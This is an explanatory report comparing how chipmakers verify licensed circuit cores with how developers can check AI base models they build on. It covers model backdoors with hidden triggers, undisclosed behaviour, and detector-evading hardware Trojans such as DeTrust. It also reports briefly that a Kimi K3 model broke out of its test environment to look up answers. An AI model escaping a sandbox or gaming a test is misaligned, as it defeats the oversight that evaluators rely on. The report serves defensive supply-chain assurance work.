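# Verifying inherited behaviour in products built on licensed AI models, compared with licensed chip designs

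## What a buyer inherits from a licensed chip design or AI model

Many AI products run on a model that another company trained. The company selling the product adapts the model and builds software around it, but also inherits the model's behaviour, including behaviour it was never told about. Chipmakers have faced a similar problem for decades, because modern chips routinely contain circuit designs licensed from other companies. They have developed ways to examine these designs before relying on them and to settle by contract who is responsible for a fault. How much of this applies to AI depends on what the buyer receives in each case.

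### Licensed cores

The main processor in a phone is a system-on-chip, a single piece of silicon that holds computing units, a memory controller, a graphics unit, encryption circuits and many other blocks. Most companies license some of these blocks rather than design them all. The licensed blocks are called intellectual property (IP) cores, and they are reusable circuit designs that a supplier sells to many customers. The company that combines the licensed cores with its own circuits is called the integrator.

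Integrators license chip cores that the supplier has already verified because this saves money and time on design and checking and gets products to market sooner, as Mishra, Tehranipoor and Bhunia (2017) explain in *Security and Trust Vulnerabilities in Third-Party IPs*. They also explain that a licensed core can contain a malicious implant, or an undocumented interface for testing and debugging that works as a backdoor.

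Cores come in two main forms. A soft core is source code in a language for describing circuits, such as Verilog. The integrator's engineers can read it, simulate it, and run it through their own design software, which turns it into a network of logic gates and then into a layout. A hard core is the finished layout, the pattern of shapes that a factory will print on silicon, and it usually fits only one manufacturing process. Suppliers can tune a hard core for speed or size, and they reveal less of their design, which leaves the integrator with much less to read.

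### Licensed models

A base model is a general-purpose AI model that a supplier trains on a very large body of text, code and often images, and that others build products on. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it does. A large model can have a trillion or more weights. Engineers do not choose them one by one, and nobody can work out the model's behaviour by reading them as one would read Verilog code. A company that builds on a base model it did not train is a downstream developer. It may use the model as it is or fine-tune it, which means changing the weights by training the model further on a smaller set of data.

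For example, Cursor, which sells an AI coding tool, launched a model called Composer 2 in March 2026 without mentioning a base model in its launch post. After reports that Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, Moonshot confirmed it in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger admitted that leaving Kimi out was "a miss", according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. Cursor's own account, Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2*, later named Kimi K2.5 as the starting point.

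*Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) explains how Cursor chose Kimi K2.5 as its base model. Cursor then trained the model further, first on a large body of mostly code and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever scored well. To choose the base model, Cursor tested candidates for coding knowledge, state tracking (following how things change over a series of steps) and perplexity (how badly a model predicts a text) on its own code. It also considered how well each would run in service. These criteria all concern capability and running cost. Cursor may have considered others, but a buyer who used only these would learn little about how the model behaves away from coding.

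Apple's case is less direct. Google and Apple jointly announced in January that the next Apple Foundation Models would be "based on Google's Gemini models" (Google, 2026). When Apple presented the five models, which power a new version of Siri, it called them "custom-built in collaboration with Google" and did not name Gemini. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* quotes Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president of AI, describing them as "distillation-based, not a wholesale adoption of Gemini". Distillation means training one model to imitate the outputs of another. If Apple used Gemini only for distillation, its products do not contain Gemini's weights, but a distilled model can pick up the original model's habits as well as its skills.

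Arrangements like Cursor's are common enough that the US Congress has looked into them. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), investigating jointly with the House committee on China, found that Chinese models with downloadable weights are already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. The investigators examined firms including Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the company behind Cursor (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). Anysphere told the committees that it plans to explore phasing out such models, citing geopolitical risk (Faisal, 2026, *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models*).

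### What a downstream developer can see

An integrator's options depend on whether it bought a soft or hard core, much as a downstream developer's options depend on which of three levels of access it has to the model.

A developer with access only through an online interface sends inputs to the supplier's servers and receives outputs. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, observe that users of AI sold as a service need not have any view of the model's inner workings. The developer can test the model on inputs of its own choosing and score the answers, but it cannot look inside, and it has no direct proof that the model has not changed since testing. This matters because an update by the supplier can break a product further down the line or make it behave unexpectedly. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Supply Chains*, attribute this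 risk to the spread of control over several organisations.

A developer that holds the weights can do much more. It can keep a fixed copy, so the model changes only when the developer changes it. It can run tests in private, record the numbers that pass through the model as it works, and compare one version with another. It can also see log probabilities, which show how likely each possible next word was under the model, and so how close the model came to giving a different answer. Holding the weights is somewhat like holding a hard core, because the developer has the complete object but will find it very hard to read.

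However, access to the weights doesn't help a buyer inspect the rest of the system. Neumann and Singh point out that the software and infrastructure around an open model can stay opaque, since each company in the chain generally sees only what it manages itself. Although anyone can download the weights of Kimi K2.5, Cursor uses the model through a third company, Fireworks AI, which hosts both the reinforcement learning and the inference.

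The fullest access adds the training records: the data, the recipe and, ideally, copies of the model saved during training. With these, a developer can search the data for suspicious examples and try to trace a behaviour to the stage of training that produced it. Companies that publish weights don't always publish these records. For Kimi K3, a later model in the same family, Moonshot released the weights, the code and a description of how it collected its data, but not the data, according to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*. Training records are the closest AI equivalent of a soft core's source code, because they produce the weights roughly as Verilog produces a layout. The comparison is loose, because an engineer can work out what a line of Verilog does in the circuit, but nobody can say with much confidence what one training document did to the model.

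A developer without the records has to rely on information from others, which loses accuracy as it is passed along. Hopkins and colleagues studied a chain of models in which each company had to explain its predictions using explanations from the companies before it. The final explanation became less faithful as the chain grew longer and wider.

### Defects, choices, accidents and sabotage

An honest defect is a mistake that the supplier would gladly fix. A core may compute a wrong result for a rare combination of inputs, and a model may state things that are false. On a stress test of Moonshot's, 23.4% of Kimi K3's claims were false, and the company cut the share to 8.3% in the next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The prompts were deliberately hard, so these are not everyday error rates. Still, every product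 built on K3.1 Pro starts out with whatever errors remain. Nobody is trying to conceal such a defect, and a developer that runs enough tests on its own kind of work will usually find it.

The same release contains a good example of a deliberate, disclosed choice. Moonshot noticed that its model got steadily better at breaking into software as training went on. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company traced this skill to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning, and removed both before the open release while keeping ordinary coding tasks. To measure the effect, Moonshot gave each model the source code of a program such as the Linux kernel, the compiled program and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, which the model had to use to run its own code. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks within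 three attempts, while the released model solved 81%.

AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) confirms that Moonshot announced the cuts when it introduced the model in October 2026, so a buyer doesn't have to search for them. The older Kimi K3 solved only 33.3% of the same tasks, so the new model still doesn't suit a developer that wants one with little ability to hack. A developer that wants to find holes in its own software gets a slightly weaker tool, and would have to measure for itself whether the cuts also reduced other abilities, such as writing secure code. It can run a hacking test on the released weights and check whether they score about 81%, but it cannot repeat the comparison with the uncut version, because Moonshot did not release that version.

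Hidden behaviour is behaviour that appears only under some conditions and that the supplier did not disclose. Often nobody planted it. Maier says nobody at Moonshot trained the model to hack on purpose and that the skill came with training on broad coding data. If the company had not looked, or had looked and kept quiet, its customers would have inherited the skill without knowing. Constantin mentions that in August Kimi K3 broke out of the closed environment where it was taking a test and looked up the answers online, which its supplier probably did not want either.

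A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone deliberately planted and that a particular input or condition, called the trigger, activates. A coding model with a backdoor might write sound code until a request contains a certain phrase, and then insert a security hole. The counterpart in chips is the hardware Trojan, which is malicious circuitry hidden in a design. Accidental flaws may be just as rare, but the big difference for a tester is that an attacker chooses the backdoor's trigger, and will choose one that ordinary tests are unlikely to hit.

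Outside testers may be unable to tell whether a model's behaviour was planted deliberately or arose by accident. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that Kimi K2 Thinking, another Moonshot model, was highly censored in Chinese and relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. A developer that tested only in English would have missed most of this. The result doesn't show whether someone trained the censorship in deliberately or the model picked it up from the Chinese text it learned from. The distinction may not matter much to a developer deciding whether to ship a product, but it matters a great deal for deciding how hard to search for such behaviour and who should pay if something goes wrong, which depends partly on the licence terms.

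### A part without a specification

The most serious difference between licensed chip designs and AI models is in what counts as correct. A core comes with a specification, in which the supplier states which signals the circuit must accept, what it must return, and how quickly. An integrator can check the core against this specification. Engineers can also use equivalence checking to prove automatically that two descriptions of a circuit compute the same function. Specifications have gaps, and in particular they seldom list everything a core must never do, so a core can meet its specification and still contain a Trojan. But the supplier and the integrator can agree on what counts as a fault in the functions the specification covers.

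No comparable specification covers the behaviour of a base model. A supplier can publish test scores and a statement of how it wants the model to act, and a downstream developer can write down what its own product needs. But neither comes close to defining the right response to every request a user might type, so it is sometimes unclear whether a behaviour is a fault. Cognition, another maker of coding tools, built its SWE-1.7 model on Kimi K2.7 and found that the base model completed 87% of tasks that other models refuse over human-rights concerns. Cognition treated this as a problem and trained its own model to behave differently, but Moonshot might equally say that its model did what users asked.

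Fine-tuning also changes a licensed model's own weights, and afterwards nobody can easily say which behaviour came from the supplier and which from the developer. In the formal account by Hopkins and colleagues, different combinations of earlier components and training steps can produce final models that behave the same way, so one cannot work backwards from the behaviour to its source. They also describe cases where a supplier makes a change that no adjustment by the developer can reverse. They contrast Lego bricks, which keep their shape when joined, with a blended soup. A licensed core inside a chip is closer to the brick, because it keeps its boundary and engineers can watch the signals that cross it.

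A product may also inherit behaviour from models further back than the one it was built on. A developer usually knows which model it built on, but much less often knows what went into that model. The House Homeland Security Committee maintains that much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If so, a company that builds on a Chinese base model may inherit behaviour from an American model it never licensed.

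Developers and researchers disagree about what could justify relying on a base model. Some would test the model on the work it will do and on attempts to make it misbehave, then adopt it if it passes. Anyone with access to an online interface can do this, but the tests may not include the input that triggers a backdoor. Others would scan the weights for traces of a backdoor, which requires access to the weights but not a clean copy of the model. A developer who has a clean copy, and some reason to trust it, can compare the two and concentrate on what changed. Some put more faith in provenance, the record of where a model, its data and its later changes came from, and in outside assessors who can examine what the customer cannot. Others think none of these methods will ever rule out hidden behaviour, so the developer should assume it may be there and limit which files the model can open, which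 actions it can take without a person's approval, and how much damage one bad answer can cause.

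## How chipmakers qualify and verify a licensed core

Before relying on a licensed core, an integrator gathers evidence from the supplier, the factory that will make the chip, earlier customers' experience, and its own engineers. The cheap checks come first, because a mistake costs far more to fix once the factory has made the chip.

### The supplier's questionnaire

Around 2000, many chip companies complained about the quality of the cores they licensed. Kathy Werner, who worked on the problem at the VSI Alliance, an industry consortium, recalls that buyers looked first at what a core did and then mostly at its price. She also recalls that suppliers had no consistent way to show whether a core suited a given purpose. The chip-design software makers Mentor Graphics and Synopsys had already published a scoring spreadsheet, but much of it was ambiguous. The Alliance built its Quality IP metric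 on that spreadsheet and on other companies' checklists, and released it in 2003.

The metric is a set of spreadsheets that the supplier fills in with yes-or-no answers. Each question's priority is "imperative", "rule" or "guideline". If a core fails an imperative, the integrator may be unable to use it at all. Failing a rule may make the core much more expensive to use, and guidelines cover good practice. The imperatives include documents that fully define the core's interfaces and proof that all the supplier's simulations of the source code finished and passed. Integrators can change the priorities for their own projects. Cells turn red, orange or green depending on the answers. Werner (2005), in *QIP metric streamlines the process*, estimated that an integrator could get a general impression in a few minutes and work through the details in an hour or less.

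Hardly any companies used the first version except the few that had developed it. It had about 300 questions in a single sheet, and suppliers had to become paying members of the Alliance to get it, EE Times (2006) reported when version 2.0 came out that January. LSI Logic, a chipmaker that used the first version, found it "a huge amount of work". Version 2.0 was free and had separate sheets for the supplier's general capabilities, the design team's practices and the core itself, so a supplier needed to fill in only the last sheet for each new core. It also hid questions that earlier answers had made irrelevant.

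It isn't clear that integrators strongly wanted the metric. In an EE Times survey of 220 people, 14% thought a scorecard or something similar was highly important, and another 39% thought it was somewhat important. The president of Cast, a small supplier that had adopted the metric, said few customers asked for it. The standards body IEEE (2011) later published a machine-readable format for the same kind of information, but now lists that format as inactive.

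The metric's main weakness is that nobody outside the supplier checks the answers. The Alliance's chief technology officer, Gary Delp, said that the metric "does not guarantee the quality". A questionnaire can still expose a missing manual or a careless test procedure before the integrator has spent much money, but not a lie or a bug that the supplier doesn't know about. A downstream developer could send a similar questionnaire to the supplier of a base model, but would have the same trouble with the answers.

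### Design checks

TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker, goes further and examines evidence about the cores themselves. Under its TSMC9000 programme, suppliers submit reports and data on each core, and TSMC scores the core and posts the results for its customers. By 2024 TSMC had more than 83,000 items in its portfolio of cores and circuit libraries, so no customer could examine more than a few of them independently.

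For soft cores, TSMC set up a standard series of tests with Atrenta, a maker of design-checking software. The software checks for common coding mistakes, states the circuit could enter but never leave, and signals that pass unsafely between parts of the circuit running on different clocks. It also makes early estimates of speed, area, and how easily a factory could test the finished circuit. Each core passes or fails against fixed thresholds. Around 20 suppliers had signed up when Atrenta's Bernard Murphy described the scheme, almost three years after it began.

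Murphy acknowledges that none of these checks test whether the core works correctly. A multiplier that gave wrong answers could pass all of them. Murphy thought it impractical for suppliers to hand over their test suites, and Atrenta was instead working on an independent measure of how thoroughly a supplier's tests had exercised the design.

A hard core is a finished layout, so TSMC can check it more closely against the factory's needs. McLellan (2014), in *Granite River Labs and TSMC Expand Agreement*, listed seven steps, each more expensive than the last, of which the first three take place before anyone makes a chip:

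1. The physical review confirms that the factory can print the shapes in the layout, that the layout matches the circuit diagram, and that electric charge building up during manufacture won't damage the transistors.
2. The manufacturability review looks for shapes that obey the rules but may still come out badly.
3. The pre-silicon assessment covers the design's safety margins and the files that customers will need to fit the core into their own chips.

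### Test chips and production records

In the fourth step, the supplier has a test chip made. TSMC reviews the design before manufacture and the supplier's measurements afterwards. In the fifth step, the factory deliberately makes some wafers near the edges of its normal variation, where transistors come out faster or slower than usual, and the supplier measures the core again. The trade site Design & Reuse reports that Sidense, a supplier of memory cores, had to measure its product across a range of manufacturing conditions, voltages and temperatures, and qualify it on three production lots.

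The evidence up to this point comes largely from the supplier's own reports. The sixth step is an audit, in which TSMC's test laboratory checks the supplier's results. In 2014 TSMC extended this step by bringing in an outside company, Granite River Labs, to test high-speed interfaces. The seventh step is volume production of customers' chips containing the core. For cars, where a failure can kill, TSMC runs a stricter version called TSMC9000A, which adds a checklist before and after the test chip.

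A customer choosing a core can look up its scores, whether TSMC has labelled it as having known issues, and how much other companies have used it. TSMC can track usage because suppliers put an identifying tag in the core, which TSMC can find in the designs that customers send for manufacture. Customers can't easily get these usage records elsewhere, since a supplier has little reason to disclose that nobody has used its core.

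McLellan thinks successful large-scale production is itself a guarantee of quality for cores on mature manufacturing processes. That seems right for faults that show up in ordinary use, because thousands of customers' products amount to a very long test. The argument is less convincing for a feature that earlier customers switched off, or for a fault that only a rare combination of inputs triggers. TSMC doesn't promise that a core proven on silicon will work in every design.

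### Why integrators repeat the checks

Most cores are configurable. An integrator may be able to choose the size of a processor core's memory, leave out the floating-point unit or add a debugging port. A core with only 20 on-off options has more than a million configurations, and the supplier will have certified only a few common ones, probably not including the one the integrator wants. Murphy reports that some large customers therefore rerun the supplier's checks on their own configuration. They can do this automatically, but only if the supplier has included the necessary files.

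A core that works correctly by itself can also fail when it is connected to the rest of the chip. Nikolic, in *Is Your System's Security preserved?*, describes how an integrator tested a licensed security core in a chip for self-driving cars. The core's job was to check and decrypt the chip's software at start-up, lock the debugging ports that an attacker might use, and then switch on the main processor. The supplier had tested the core but could not test its connections to the rest of the chip, because it didn't know how the integrator would arrange them. It also could not supply the final start-up code, because it didn't know the chip's power-up sequence.

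Nikolic proposes at least eight tests for the integrated core, covering start-up in secure and non-secure modes, requests for encryption and random numbers, access through the debugging ports, alarms, and speed. The tests found several bugs. In one, the chip supplied the main processor's clock signal too late, so the processor missed the security core's command to switch on. In another, the rest of the chip timed out and treated the security core as dead, because the engineers had underestimated how long start-up would take. The most worrying bug was in the wiring around the core, which still let commands through a debugging port after the core had correctly locked it.

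Nikolic left out attacks that recover secret keys from signs such as a circuit's power use, because the supplier had already tested for them on the core alone. This saved work, but the integrator had to rely on the supplier for that part of the evidence. Nikolic also found start-up failures very hard to diagnose, because the engineers couldn't see how the core worked inside and had little beyond its error codes to go on.

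### What ARM required of Marvell

Contracts for cores are usually secret, but Marvell, an American chip company, filed one with the US financial regulator, blacking out the prices and some other numbers. Marvell's *Technology License Agreement* (2001) with ARM, the British processor designer, covers two soft processor cores, the ARM946E-S and ARM966E-S. The cores are long out of date, but the contract is unusually explicit about who had to verify what.

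Clause 1.21 defines a compliant core as one that executes every instruction (a basic processor command) in a published ARM instruction set and no others. Each instruction must also take the number of clock cycles given in ARM's datasheet, and the core must pass ARM's functional test vectors, which are prepared inputs with known correct outputs.

Specifications usually lack limits like the ban on additional instructions. But this ban restricted what Marvell could build, probably because ARM wanted to stop licensees from adding their own instructions and splitting the market for ARM software. ARM did not promise in the clause that its own source code contained nothing extra. Even a core with no extra instructions could contain a hidden function, such as one triggered when an ordinary instruction handles a particular number.

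Marvell then had to show that its version of the core was compliant. Its design software would turn ARM's source code into a network of logic gates, called a netlist. After laying out the circuit, Marvell would produce a second netlist that included the delays in the physical wires. Clause 3.3 sets out one way to verify the result:

1. An equivalence checker compares the first netlist with ARM's source code.
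2. The checker compares the second netlist with the first.
3. Marvell simulates ARM's test vectors on the second netlist.
4. Timing analysis confirms that signals arrive when they should.

Marvell would send the logs to ARM once they showed no errors, or once the two companies had agreed to waive any that remained. ARM then had ten working days to reply. The companies would repeat the process until the netlist passed or Marvell withdrew it, and ARM could later audit Marvell's records.

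Equivalence checking is the strongest of these steps, because it covers every possible input. Suppose the source code describes an output that is on when *a* is on and at least one of *b* and *c* is on:

*a* AND (*b* OR *c*)

The design software might build this instead:

(*a* AND *b*) OR (*a* AND *c*)

The checker feeds both outputs into a gate that switches on only when they differ, then searches for values of *a*, *b* and *c* that switch it on. None of the eight possible combinations does, so the two circuits are equivalent. A block with 64 inputs has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ combinations, which would take nearly 600 years to try at a billion per second, so the checker works on the logical formulas to prove that no input switches the gate on. For circuits that store information, it typically pairs the storage elements in the two descriptions and compares the logic feeding each pair. If the source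 code matches the first netlist and the first netlist matches the second, the source code matches the second too. The proof covers only the circuit's logic, so Marvell also needed the timing analysis.

The contract also let Marvell skip the equivalence checks and instead simulate ARM's test vectors and its architectural validation suite, a larger set of test programs. Marvell could also propose its own procedure at least 90 days before sending the design to the factory. If these methods failed, it had to make a test chip, run ARM's tests on it and send ARM the results with five samples. Simulation is weaker evidence than an equivalence proof because it covers only the inputs that somebody thought to include.

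Clause 2.5 barred Marvell from distributing chips containing the core until ARM had accepted the results. Before then, Marvell could distribute a limited number of prototypes if it gave ARM written evidence that the recipients knew the chips had not passed verification and had agreed to keep their use of them confidential.

These checks show that Marvell's chip was faithful to ARM's design, but not that the design was free of hidden functions. ARM supplied the source code, the test vectors and the validation suite, so every comparison used ARM's own material as the trusted reference. If the source code had contained an undocumented function, the equivalence checker would have confirmed that Marvell had copied it correctly. ARM's test vectors would have been unlikely to trigger it, particularly if ARM didn't know it was there. Marvell's engineers could read the source code, but the verification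 clauses didn't require them to look for such a function. A downstream developer that confirms its copy of a base model is identical to the supplier's is in much the same position.

ARM also kept some control over what counted as a fault. For two years it had to correct, as far as reasonably possible, defects that made the core behave differently from its documentation. But if ARM decided that the documentation was wrong, it could correct that instead of the core, unless this stopped Marvell from selling its product.

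### Assumptions of use

Whether a fault is dangerous depends on the product. The same memory controller might end up in a car's brakes or its radio, and the supplier may not know which. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, calls a part developed when its final use is unknown a "safety element out of context".

The supplier guesses what the final product will need, records these guesses as assumptions of use, designs the part to suit them, and passes them on with the part. The integrator, who knows what the final product is, must then check whether the assumptions hold. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 11* (2018) applies this method to semiconductors, including licensed cores. Part 11 is guidance on how to meet the standard's requirements, and other interpretations are possible.

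One of its examples involves a memory that corrects small errors itself and reports each one to the processor. The supplier assumed that software would handle these reports, but the integrator left that software out to make the system faster and had the chip send the error signal directly to the outside instead. Nothing was wrong with the memory, but any safety figure that relied on the missing software would have needed recalculating.

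Sometimes the integrator can make up for a weakness in the part. In another of ISO's examples, an analogue-to-digital converter has no built-in fault detection, so its supplier has to assume that none of its faults will be caught. The integrator's software then catches some of them by checking the converter's readings for consistency.

The integrator remains responsible for checking. Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions*, part of the chip supplier's safety documentation, makes the system integrator responsible for verifying and fulfilling every assumption. A certificate from an outside assessor can help, but Design & Reuse's *Fundamentals of Semiconductor ISO 26262 Certification* says it doesn't replace the integrator's own analysis, because suppliers analyse particular configurations and uses that may not match the customer's.

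Integrators sometimes check assumptions too late. Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262* describes designers who read an assumption, expect their design to satisfy it, and discover when the design is almost complete that they had misunderstood it. In *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*, Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues complained that an earlier edition of the standard gave no guidance on how to record and check assumptions systematically. They proposed attaching "contracts" to each part that pair what it guarantees with the conditions under which the guarantee holds. This would make a missing condition easier to spot, though somebody still has to think of the condition.

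If the supplier provides no supporting information, ISO suggests the integrator may have to rely on the core's record in use. If that record isn't good enough, the integrator has to change the core's role in the design, for example by adding a second part that works differently, so that the two are unlikely to fail together. A downstream developer whose supplier discloses very little has similar options, but a model's record in use is worth less if the supplier keeps updating the model.

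The method could be useful for base models even when suppliers do disclose information. A supplier might state that it tested the model only in English, or that it assumed during testing that a person would approve every command before it ran. A developer could check its product against these statements without seeing inside the model. The statements would not cover behaviour the supplier didn't know about. ISO 26262 is also mainly about malfunctions, not sabotage.

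### Security annotations

Accellera, a standards organisation for the electronics industry, has a comparable method for security. Suppliers normally deliver the source code or netlist with some tests and documents, but no account of the security risks the integrator takes on. Accellera's *Security Annotation for Electronic Design Integration Standard* (2021) is meant to fill that gap.

Under the standard, the supplier first lists the core's assets, meaning anything that needs protection, such as an encryption key or a register that controls the core's behaviour. For each asset, design software or an engineer lists the ports and settings through which someone could observe or influence it. The supplier can also look up known weaknesses for that type of circuit in a public or private database. Finally, the supplier records what kind of protection the asset needs. For example, a key needs to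 stay secret, while a timer may only need to keep running correctly.

The integrator receives these annotations as machine-readable files. Accellera strongly recommends, but doesn't require, that the integrator use the supplier's list of assets to regenerate the list of ports and settings from the core itself, then compare the result with the supplier's version. If they differ, the supplier may have changed the source code after writing the annotations or made an error in producing them, and the two companies need to resolve the difference before going further. The integrator then decides which risks matter in its own chip. It may add protection, accept the risk or choose another core.

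The integrator learns more from this comparison than from a questionnaire, because it ties the supplier's statements to the circuit. If the supplier has overlooked a port that leads to a listed asset, the integrator has a good chance of finding it. But the comparison starts from the supplier's list of assets, and IEEE's *Asset Identification for Electronic Design IP* warns that a mistake in that list invalidates everything built on it. The white paper also criticises the standard for giving little guidance on how to identify assets. Accellera contributed the standard to IEEE in January 2023 as the starting point for a successor (Accellera, 2023).

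Accellera acknowledges that its standard assumes a trusted supplier, one that acts "in good faith by providing complete collateral". A supplier that had planted a hardware Trojan could leave the affected circuits off the list of assets, and the integrator's version of the files would still match the supplier's.

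## What chip checks find when the supplier may be hostile

A supplier that has planted a hardware Trojan can pass all the checks described so far. Researchers have spent more than a decade developing methods for finding Trojans and ways to evade those methods.

### Why ordinary tests miss a Trojan

*VeriTrust* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes Trojans that replace part of a circuit's normal function from Trojans that add a function and leave the rest alone. Thorough testing will probably expose a replacement, because it makes the circuit give wrong answers. But almost all published Trojans are additions, which change nothing until triggered.

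Engineers don't design ordinary tests to find what a hostile supplier has added. *An Automated Pre-silicon IP Trustworthiness Assessment for Hardware Assurance* (Hallman, Landoll and colleagues) notes that even advanced methods mainly test intended uses. Engineers can't test everything else either. *A Red Team/Blue Team Assessment of Functional Analysis Methods for Malicious Circuit* (Waksman, Rajendran and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a time bomb that goes off after 2⁴⁰ clock cycles. A chip running at a billion cycles a second reaches that count in about 18 minutes, but a simulator running at 10,000 cycles a second would need about three and a half years.

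With a trusted reference, the integrator could use equivalence checking to expose an added function. But Nahiyan, Sadi and colleagues (2018) note in *Hardware Trojan Detection through Information Flow Security Verification* that a company that buys a core normally has no trusted version to compare it with. Hallman and colleagues say that independent models exist for a few critical designs, such as processor cores that use the open RISC-V instruction set, but that developing one for another core may cost too much. *Detection of Hardware Trojans in Third-Party Intellectual Property Using Untrusted Modules* suggests comparing two similar untrusted designs and investigating any difference in function. The integrator would need two versions of the same core, and would still miss a Trojan that was in both.

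### Flagging logic that rarely matters

A trigger must almost never go off during testing, so one approach is to look for logic that almost never affects anything. Suppose a circuit should grant a request only if the user has permission. Its output is *r* AND *p*, where *r* is the request and *p* is the permission. A Trojan adds two trigger signals, *t₁* and *t₂*, and ignores the permission when both are on:

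(*r* AND *p*) OR (*r* AND *t₁* AND *t₂*)

FANCI, a tool from Columbia University, calculates a "control value" for each input, which is the share of input combinations in which flipping that input changes the output. Flipping *t₁* changes the output only when *t₂* and *r* are on and *p* is off. This is true of two of the 16 combinations here, so the control value of *t₁* is 0.125. The values for *p* and *r* are 0.375 and 0.625. FANCI combines the values for each wire, for example by averaging them, and flags wires that score below a threshold. It needs only the source code or the netlist. For large circuits, it estimates control values from a sample of combinations.

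VeriTrust also needs the integrator's tests. It records which input combinations occurred during testing, treats the others as irrelevant, and looks for inputs that the output then doesn't depend on. If the tests never turned on *t₁* and *t₂* together, the recorded behaviour is *r* AND *p*, so VeriTrust flags both trigger signals as unnecessary. It also flags harmless inputs that the tests didn't exercise properly, so poor test coverage produces many false alarms.

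Both tools caught every Trojan in Trust-Hub, a public collection of test cases. In a harder test, a 2013 contest, research teams from several continents hid Trojans for FANCI's developers to find. Waksman and colleagues report that the developers caught every stealthy Trojan, including one triggered by a 66-bit code. They missed most of the Trojans that were active often, such as one switched on by the chip's reset signal. Ordinary tests ought to catch these, but hurried testers may neglect the reset signal.

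One team split its Trojan's logic into many short stages separated by registers, which hold a signal until the next clock cycle. The developers could see from the netlist that something was wrong, but had trouble working out what the Trojan did. FANCI mostly analysed the logic on each side of a register separately.

### How DeTrust avoids detection

*DeTrust* (Zhang, Yuan and Xu, 2014) presents a general method of exploiting this weakness to hide Trojans. All three researchers had helped design VeriTrust, which has the same weakness.

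One example in DeTrust is a Trojan with 64 trigger inputs. If all 64 enter a single block of logic, each has a control value of about 2⁻⁶⁵, far below FANCI's suggested threshold of 0.001. DeTrust instead feeds at most four trigger inputs into each block. The first layer of blocks reduces the 64 inputs to 16 signals, registers hold these, and a second layer reduces them to four. An input to a four-input AND gate affects the output only when the other three are on, which is the case in two of the 16 input combinations. Its control value is therefore 0.125, which is too high for FANCI to flag.

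An attacker can also spread a trigger over time. A block that compares all 128 bits of a password at once would match random data in any given clock cycle with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, and it would have tiny control values. If the password instead arrives four bits at a time over 32 cycles, each piece matches with probability 2⁻⁴, or one in 16, and a small, ordinary-looking block can check it. All 32 pieces still have to match, so the overall probability is (2⁻⁴)³² = 2⁻¹²⁸, and tests are no more likely to set off the Trojan.

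The circuit must also store how much of the password has arrived, and DeTrust divides this storage among several small circuits so that it doesn't stand out either. Spreading the trigger over time isn't enough by itself. One contest team supplied its trigger one bit at a time, and FANCI still flagged the logic.

To get past VeriTrust, DeTrust mixes the trigger with the circuit's normal function. The permission circuit could be built like this, with registers holding the three intermediate signals:

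- *h₁* = *r* AND *t₁*
- *h₂* = *p* OR *t₂*
- *h₃* = *r* AND *p* AND NOT *t₁*
- output = (*h₁* AND *h₂*) OR *h₃*

When both triggers are on, the circuit grants every request. But *h₁* and *h₂* are also both on when a user with permission makes a request while only *t₁* is on. Ordinary tests can easily produce that combination, so VeriTrust finds nothing unused in the final step. The attack works only if the tests turn on the trigger signals separately, so the attacker has to guess roughly what the tests will cover.

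Zhang and colleagues hid one such Trojan in OpenRISC, an open-source processor. The Trojan needed about 80 lines of code and gave an attacker full control whenever a particular instruction occurred twice in a row. They put similar Trojans into four other circuits, and FANCI missed all five at its suggested threshold. When they raised the threshold just far enough to catch the Trojans, FANCI wrongly flagged 31% to 44% of wires. The rate was highest for OpenRISC, whose engineers would have had to examine almost half of a 143,172-gate circuit to find a 184-gate Trojan. In a separate experiment, VeriTrust missed all ten Trojans that the researchers redesigned with DeTrust.

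Analysing several stages together would expose many of these Trojans. But the integrator doesn't know how many stages a Trojan covers, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of stages. Zhang and colleagues think it is more practical to focus on the most sensitive parts of a chip, such as its encryption circuits.

Commercial tools have trouble too. Hallman and colleagues, several of whom worked for the software company OneSpin, tested the company's scanner on 90 designs. The scanner looks for suspicious patterns in source code, and it missed the Trojans in ten of the designs. It did much worse when the Aerospace Corporation hid nine Trojans in three realistic designs, finding only one of the Trojans. The ones it missed counted ordinary events, as a lot of normal code does. The scanner also raised a false alarm over a debugging port that responded to a specific sequence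 of inputs, which is normal for such ports but can also be how a Trojan behaves.

Some researchers train machine-learning models to recognise Trojans instead. These detectors usually need trusted designs to learn from, and the suspect core may look very different from them. *Third-Party Hardware IP Assurance against Trojans through Supervised Learning and Post-processing* (2021) describes a method that doesn't need trusted designs and cuts false alarms by up to 92.85%. But in *Design of AI Trojans for Evading Machine Learning-based Detection of Hardware Trojans*, Pan and Mishra designed a backdoor for a machine-learning detector. An integrator that relies on somebody else's trained detector therefore runs the same risk of inheriting a backdoor as a developer who builds on a licensed AI model.

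### Proving security properties

An integrator can also write a rule for what a core must never do and try to prove that the core obeys it. Rajendran, Vedula and Karri (2015), in *Detecting malicious modifications of data in third-party intellectual property cores*, proposed this to show that nothing in a core can corrupt critical data such as secret keys. Rajendran, Dhandayuthapany and colleagues applied a similar method to leaks in *Formal Security Verification of Third Party Intellectual Property Cores for Information Leakage*. Software called a model checker searches for any sequence of inputs that breaks the rule. Unlike a simulation, it covers every possible sequence, but only up to a certain number of clock cycles.

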